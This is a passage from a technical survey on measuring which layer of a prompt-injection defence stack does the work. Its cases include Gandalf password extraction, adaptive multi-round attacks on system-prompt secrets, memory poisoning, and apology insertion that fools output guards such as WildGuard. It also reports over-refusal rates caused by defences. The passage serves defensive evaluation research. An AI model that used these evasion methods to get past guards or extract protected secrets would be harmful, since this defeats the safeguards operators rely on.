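In November 2026, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed 19 layered defences against prompt injection, twelve found through keyword searches and seven through a search with fixed inclusion rules. Sixteen of the evaluations remove or isolate parts, and five try a different model in one of the stages. None makes a stage return the same verdict for every input or reports what share of the traffic reaching a later stage consists of attacks.

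The criticism applies most strongly to the seven defences that send only uncertain or suspicious inputs to a later stage, and six of those seven are tested by removing or isolating parts. The survey is a sample, not a systematic review, and it includes the researchers' own CASCADE. They used an LLM to help classify the papers.

Only one of the 19, *ADR* (2026), clearly states where traffic goes when a stage is removed. It describes a system at Uber that detects attacks on AI agents. A cheap triage model settles sessions that are clearly harmless and sends the rest to a more expensive reasoning agent. When the developers removed triage, they sent every session to the reasoning agent. Recall rose from 66.7% to 80.5%, but false alarms rose from zero to two, cost per task by 29%, and average response time by 52%.

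The paper reports where the traffic went, so a reader can see that the experiment compares a lightweight first check with a heavier check on everything. Without that detail, someone who looked only at recall might conclude that triage was harmful. The test had only 42 attacks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

SafeHarness illustrates the opposite problem. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined its code and found that one LLM check runs only after a text pattern has matched. The system flags an input if either the pattern or the LLM identifies an attack, so every input that reaches the LLM is already flagged, and the LLM's verdict can't change that. The developers' layer test switches the LLM and the patterns off together, so it can't show that the LLM's verdict has no effect on flagging. The LLM might still help by rewriting the text that the agent receives, but the code inspection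 couldn't measure this.

CASCADE's LLM reviewer could recommend allowing an input that the system had referred to a person. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's audit it did so 93 times, and CASCADE's policy code accepted none of the recommendations. In 90 of those cases the reviewer had judged the input not malicious. Accepting those 90 verdicts would have cleared 57 harmless inputs and 33 attacks. An experiment that only switched the reviewer on and off would have shown that no inputs were cleared, but not that the policy code was the reason.

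CASCADE's full system detected 1,173 more attacks than its rule engine did alone, but the two used different rules, so the difference can't all be attributed to the later stages. A builder who compares a system with and without a layer should check that the other components are the same.

### Reporting rules and an automated check

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* proposes three rules for reporting such experiments. For each routed stage, a paper should state what share of the inputs are attacks, how many inputs a "benign" verdict can release, and how many of those are harmless. A paper that reports deleting a stage should explain what happens to the stage's inputs and which outcomes count as blocks. BARBICAN, for instance, has an outcome called "allow_limited", which the researchers count as an allow because the tool call still runs. Counting it as a block would remove nearly all of the arbitrator's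 measured influence.

The remaining rule is to run constant substitutions alongside every deletion, and a transplant if a stronger classifier is available. The substitutions are easy to run because they need no new model, and they also test the benchmark. If holding the verdict constant makes no measurable difference, the benchmark provides no evidence that the real verdicts are useful.

Programmers use the same idea to test their tests. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) describes replacing a whole function with one that always returns "true", then with one that always returns "false". If every test still passes both times, the tests aren't checking what the function does. The paper cites an earlier analysis of 19 open-source projects, in which the median share of such functions was 10.1%.

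Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned this into an automated check that developers can run whenever they change the code. It compares the real stage with both constants. If a "benign" verdict can release enough harmless inputs (25 in their test), it also compares the stage with random verdicts. The check fails if the stage isn't significantly better than these substitutes, unless the developers have declared it redundant.

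To see what the check would miss, they planted four kinds of fault in the simulated cascade. They compared the check with a regression test, which looks for a significant drop in the whole system's accuracy, and a monitor that tracks the stage's AUC. The table shows how many times each method detected the fault in 42 configurations.

| Planted fault | Automated check | Regression test | AUC monitor |
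|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's scores are reversed | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| The scores are mostly random noise | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| No "benign" verdict can release anything | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| The classifier's threshold has shifted | 8 | 15 | 0 |

The automated check is best at finding a stage whose verdicts can't affect the output. The AUC monitor can't detect that fault because the classifier hasn't changed, but it is better at finding a damaged classifier. The regression test is better at finding a shifted threshold, which the automated check misses if the stage has become worse but still beats both constants.

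The researchers report no false alarms, but they count a false alarm only if the check flags a healthy stage that already beats both constants. In 25 of the 42 configurations, the healthy stage didn't beat both constants, so the check flagged it before anyone planted a fault. Those flags may be correct, but a developer would still have to decide whether to keep the stage, change the release rule or declare the stage redundant.

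They also ran the check on six past versions of BARBICAN, using the same arbitrator model in each because the older model files were missing. In the early versions, a memory of known attacks still contained entries from the test set. The arbitrator received 18,830 prompts, and its "benign" verdict could release 3,309 harmless ones. When the tokenizer fault first appeared, the share of harmless prompts blocked rose from 43% to 65%, so the ordinary scores were enough to show a problem.

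Once the developers had cleaned the memory, the arbitrator received only 7,453 prompts and could release no harmless ones. The tokenizer fault remained but no longer visibly affected the gateway's scores. The check failed on every later version, including the one with the repaired tokenizer, because cleaning the memory had left the arbitrator with nothing useful to decide.

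## Does an attribution still hold when attackers, users or models change?

A layer's share of the stops depends on what the system received as well as on the system itself. If attacks come in several kinds, the share of all attacks that layer i stops is

Σ wₖ sᵢₖ,

where wₖ is the proportion of attacks that belong to kind k, and sᵢₖ is the fraction of that kind that layer i is the first to stop. The filter that Alotaibi and Ahmed found to block suffix attacks but not fluent ones runs first in their stack. If 90% of the attacks in a test carry the suffix and the rest are fluent, the filter stops 90% of them. If only 10% carry the suffix, it stops 10%, without any change to the system.

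Attackers also change the fractions, because they look for what a layer misses. For example, paraphrases got past Maiorano's refusal filter, and text-only guards never received requests sent as pictures. A guard model, the strongest layer in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, held one automated attack to a 3% success rate, but another attack, in which an LLM rewrites its own prompts, reached 19% with one thirtieth of the search budget.

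### People who adapt to each defence

In Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analysed a version that ran for five weeks in late 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players. The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: open chat, summarising text, or discussing only wizards.

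After an undefended tutorial, players faced a short system prompt telling the model to protect the password. Those who beat it met three stronger defences in random order. One added a substring check, which blocked responses containing the password and messages with certain wording. Another added a second LLM call that checked each exchange. The third used a longer, more detailed system prompt. A final level combined all three. An attack succeeded when the player entered the right password, so nobody had to judge the responses.

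The table shows how often players failed when the model was GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Open chat | Summarising | Wizards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 38% | 81% | 73% |
| Short prompt and substring check | 66% | 55% | 41% |
| Short prompt and LLM checker | 56% | 88% | 75% |
| Long prompt | 88% | 92% | 63% |

The substring check did better than the LLM checker in open chat but much worse in the other two tasks. A builder who measured the layers in a chatbot could easily choose the wrong one for a summariser.

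Adding a substring check probably didn't help attackers, although the table also seems to show that it did in two of the tasks. Only players who had beaten the short prompt reached the substring check, so it was tested against better attackers. The same selection affects the final level. With GPT-4 in open chat, players failed in 93% of sessions against the long prompt but in only 78% against the combination that included it, because everyone who reached the combination had already beaten all three defences.

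Pfister and colleagues could identify filter blocks exactly, because the substring check and the LLM checker both return a fixed message. They had to infer the model's refusals. The long prompt for open chat tells the model to use a set sentence when it suspects an attack, so they could search for that sentence, and they used a list of common refusal phrases to find other refusals. This method worked poorly when they resubmitted old prompts to the newer GPT-4o. Many responses avoided giving the password without using any phrase on the list, so more attacks appeared to succeed. Changing the model can therefore cause an evaluator to undercount the attacks that the model itself blocks.

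Pfister and colleagues measured overlap by sending the last prompt from each session to all three defences, leaving out prompts that the short prompt had stopped. At least one defence blocked 87% of these attacks, but only 14.5% were blocked by all three, so the defences caught substantially different attacks.

They also estimated the effect of ending a session after three blocked prompts. Combined with the other defences, this rule would have stopped 75% of the attacks that no defence had caught, because the players behind them had usually triggered blocks earlier while experimenting. Like Maiorano's session layer, the rule would get no credit in a test of single prompts. The estimate comes from replaying old sessions, though, and players who knew about the limit might have been more careful.

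### Longer attacks and an output filter

An attribution can also depend on how long the attacker keeps trying. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations of defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system prompt contained three secrets, and an attacking LLM sent ten prompts per round and learned from the responses.

After 25 rounds, only the undefended model had revealed everything. The output filter, alone or combined with the other defences, had leaked nothing, and the rest had leaked to varying degrees. Deep and colleagues then ran the attacks for up to 500 rounds. Input screening with pattern matching and an LLM suffered a critical leak at round 39. Security rules in the prompt lasted until round 49, and markers around the user's text until round 84. An instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above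 the user, failed at round 247, and rules repeated at both ends of the prompt failed at round 277. These failures were sudden, so the first 25 rounds gave little warning of them.

The output filter still leaked nothing. It deterministically blocks any response containing pieces of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks without a leak, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

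But the test could hardly have found a leak, because it counts only exact matches: a secret, the assistant's name, or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter checks for much the same matches, so it removes nearly everything the test could count. A reworded or encoded secret would get past the filter and not be counted, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. In Gandalf, where players only had to work out the password, they beat the substring check in 34% to 57% of open-chat sessions, depending on the model. The result is good evidence that a fixed rule survives persuasion, but weak evidence that it prevents secrets from leaking.

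The filter's removal loss was also small. When Deep and colleagues removed it from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a complete secret scores 0.30, so none of the 23 contained a complete secret. The other defences had each failed alone but together protected the secrets for 500 rounds. This was a single run, and the separate defences had broken suddenly, so another run might have ended differently.

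Deep and colleagues turned off the provider's safety filters for these experiments, so the results don't show what those filters would have added. In a separate test with no other defence, Gemini revealed everything by round 10 with its default safety settings and by round 9 without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, but each model in that comparison attacked itself, so the attacker changed along with the target. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

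Newer models also do worse against attackers who keep trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. What the attacker can observe matters too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against three detectors, including Prompt Guard, when the attacker could use their confidence scores. Anyone reporting a layer's share of stops should therefore also report how many attempts the attacker was allowed and what the attacker could observe.

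### Which layer blocked a harmless request?

Most requests to most applications are harmless, and when one fails, the builder needs the same record of which layer acted. Without it, the builder may blame another layer for the model's own refusals. With Alotaibi and Ahmed's suffix-detecting filter in place, 8 of 100 harmless requests went unanswered, but the filter blocked none of them. The model refuses the same 8 without any safeguards.

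How often a layer causes harmless requests to be refused depends on which requests it receives. On one set of harmless requests, a system prompt that encourages refusals raised the refusal rate to 39%, and the guard model raised it to 26%. On 400 harmless requests from another benchmark, the prompt raised the rate from 16% to 86%, and the guard model raised it to 35%. The prompt led to more refusals than the guard model on both sets, but the gap was 13 percentage points on the first and 51 on the second.

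To account for the model's ordinary refusals, Pfister and colleagues excluded every request that the undefended model refused. They then tested 1,000 ordinary chat prompts and 60 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, such as a question about how a cipher works. With GPT-4, the combined defences wrongly blocked 1.9% of the ordinary prompts and 26.3% of the borderline ones. The substring check on its own also blocked 26.3% of the borderline prompts, so it probably causes most of the wrongful blocks.

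It also matters how the layers' verdicts are combined. Across all the models, blocking a request when any of the three defences flagged it stopped 87% of attacks and let 62% of the borderline requests through. Blocking only when all three flagged it let 99% of those requests through but stopped 15% of attacks.

Some side effects of a defence don't show up as blocks. GPT-4's answers to harmless prompts were typically about 15% shorter under the long system prompt than with no defence. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, but a builder who counted only refusals would miss this change.

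### The cost of four memory defences

Agents with long-term memory save facts from conversations and retrieve them later, so an attacker can plant a false one. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of four defences against this when nobody is attacking. Sanitization blocks messages that match any of eight text patterns. Provenance checking blocks messages that didn't come from the user. Anomaly detection asks an LLM whether each message looks suspicious. A reranker asks an LLM whether to trust each memory the agent retrieves. Bhowmik ran each defence, and all four together, three times on five long conversations.

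| Defence | Harmless items withheld | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | 0 of 2,250 messages | 0% | +0.7 |
| Provenance checking | 0 of 2,250 messages | 0% | +0.8 |
| Anomaly detection | 9 of 2,250 messages | 1.5% | +4.7 |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories | 3.0% | +0.6 |
| All four | 9 messages and 101 memories | 4.5% | +4.7 |

The zero for provenance checking is uninformative because the conversations had no origin labels, so the check could never trigger. The gains of 4.7 points aren't evidence of a benefit either, because blocking one message changes which memories the agent saves afterwards, and accuracy on a single conversation changed by up to 9 points even under defences that blocked nothing.

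Most of what the reranker did also didn't show up in accuracy. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the withheld memories, and Bhowmik decided four unclear cases. Only two of the 50 gave any reason for distrust. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but the agent answered correctly without the reranker and incorrectly with it in only three of those 26 cases. A builder would need to check the log to see that the reranker regularly discarded good information, because accuracy alone would make it look harmless.

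Stacking the defences added their token overheads together but caused no measurable loss of accuracy. This may not hold on traffic that triggers the layers more often, since they blocked only three messages per run.

When Bhowmik first assembled the stack, it failed on every question. Each defence was wrapped around the next, so the reranker, which had been written to read the memory store directly, could no longer reach it and raised an error. The crash made the fault easy to notice, and Bhowmik fixed it before the reported runs. If the code had skipped the reranker instead, the results would have looked like those of a working stack whose reranker let almost everything through. Earlier code did contain a silent fault of this kind. When a call to a defence kept failing, the software recorded the item as safe. Before measuring a layer's effect, a builder should check that the layer returned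 a real verdict for every item.

### A new model changes what the other layers do

A loss of accuracy caused by a change of model can also be mistaken for the effect of a layer. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But in that test the reranker and the answers ran on GPT-4o-mini, while the undefended agent answered with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Bhowmik later found that switching the model with no defence lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, about two-thirds of the reported drop, and that the reranker accounted for the other 1.5. Neither of these smaller drops is distinguishable from zero by itself.

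An output guard is especially sensitive to the choice of model because it reads what the model writes. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine guard models on harmful responses after inserting a short refusal, such as an apology for being unable to help, and leaving the harmful content unchanged. With the refusal at the start, at least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of 282 responses. Unrelated sentences did so on 0.7%. On another test set, with the refusal at the end, WildGuard's rate was 59.4%.

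The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set included 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless, so the guard could have learned to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. Two guards trained on a wider variety of safe responses changed their verdicts on only 5% to 6% of responses, about as often as they did for unrelated sentences. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining by disabling a small part of each guard's network. For WildGuard, this cut the rate of failures at the start of a response from 37.7% to 2.9%.

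Suppose the email assistant's old model writes the phishing message directly, while its replacement apologises before writing the same message. An output guard misled by the apology could flag the old model's response but pass the new one's. The guard would then block fewer attacks, even though both models had complied. Feng and colleagues didn't make this comparison between models, but some models do mix refusals with harmful content, as InternVL3 did in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

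The same weakness can distort the count of the model's own refusals if WildGuard is the judge. The inserted sentences changed WildGuard's label from compliance to refusal on 51.5% of the harmful responses, so an evaluator could credit the new model with stopping attacks that had succeeded.

More direct evidence comes from *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which tested guards on responses from eight models to the same harmful queries. It counted how often a guard's verdict on a response changed when the guard also received the documents the model had used. Responses from gemma-7b-it produced the fewest changes in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in GPT-oss-20B. Builders therefore have to test each combination of guard and model they plan to use. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) had already found that guards' accuracy varied with the model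 that wrote the response.

Layers that read the model's activations can change even more. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison, so a builder who monitored only AUC would have missed the problem.

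Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase, without new labels. But the builder has to protect those prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful ones, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

A filter that reads only the prompt is more stable when the model changes. Three such layers in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack each had the same block rate with Llama 2 as with Vicuna. Their removal losses could still change, because they depend on what the new model refuses.

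### When to measure again

Natanzi and Tang recommend treating a model update as a security event, and they also call for tests when new documents enter an application's search index. *RADE* (2026) suggests running every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects recent changes. It measures drift between versions t and t + 1 as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the outcome of request x under version t, such as an answer or a refusal. For attribution, a builder can use the stopping layer as the outcome. D then also counts attacks that still fail but at a different layer, which an attack success rate would miss.

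Some drift will appear even if nothing has changed. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with the model's random sampling turned off, 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. The builder should therefore run the old version twice and use the difference between those runs as a baseline for judging the new version's drift.

The kind of change determines how much to repeat.

| What changed | What to measure again |
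|---|---|
| Model | Its refusals of attacks and harmless requests, the output guards' verdicts on its responses, probe thresholds, and every layer's removal loss |
| Filter version or setting | The filter's verdicts on stored inputs, any later stage that receives its traffic, and the removal losses of layers that overlap with it |
| Attack set | Every layer, with enough attempts for the attacker to adapt |
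| Ordinary traffic | Harmless requests blocked by each layer, using a recent sample |

Filters can change often. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail at the security company Sangfor. The guardrail's automated update system added protection against 14 new kinds of threat in two months. Builders who use such a product can replay stored prompts through each new version without calling the main model and run the full test when the verdicts change noticeably.

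A hosted model can change without a new version number. When Bhowmik reran old code on the same conversation, the agent saved 225 memories instead of the original 282, which Bhowmik attributes to a change in the hosted model. Builders who use hosted models should therefore also run the fixed set on a schedule, such as once a week.
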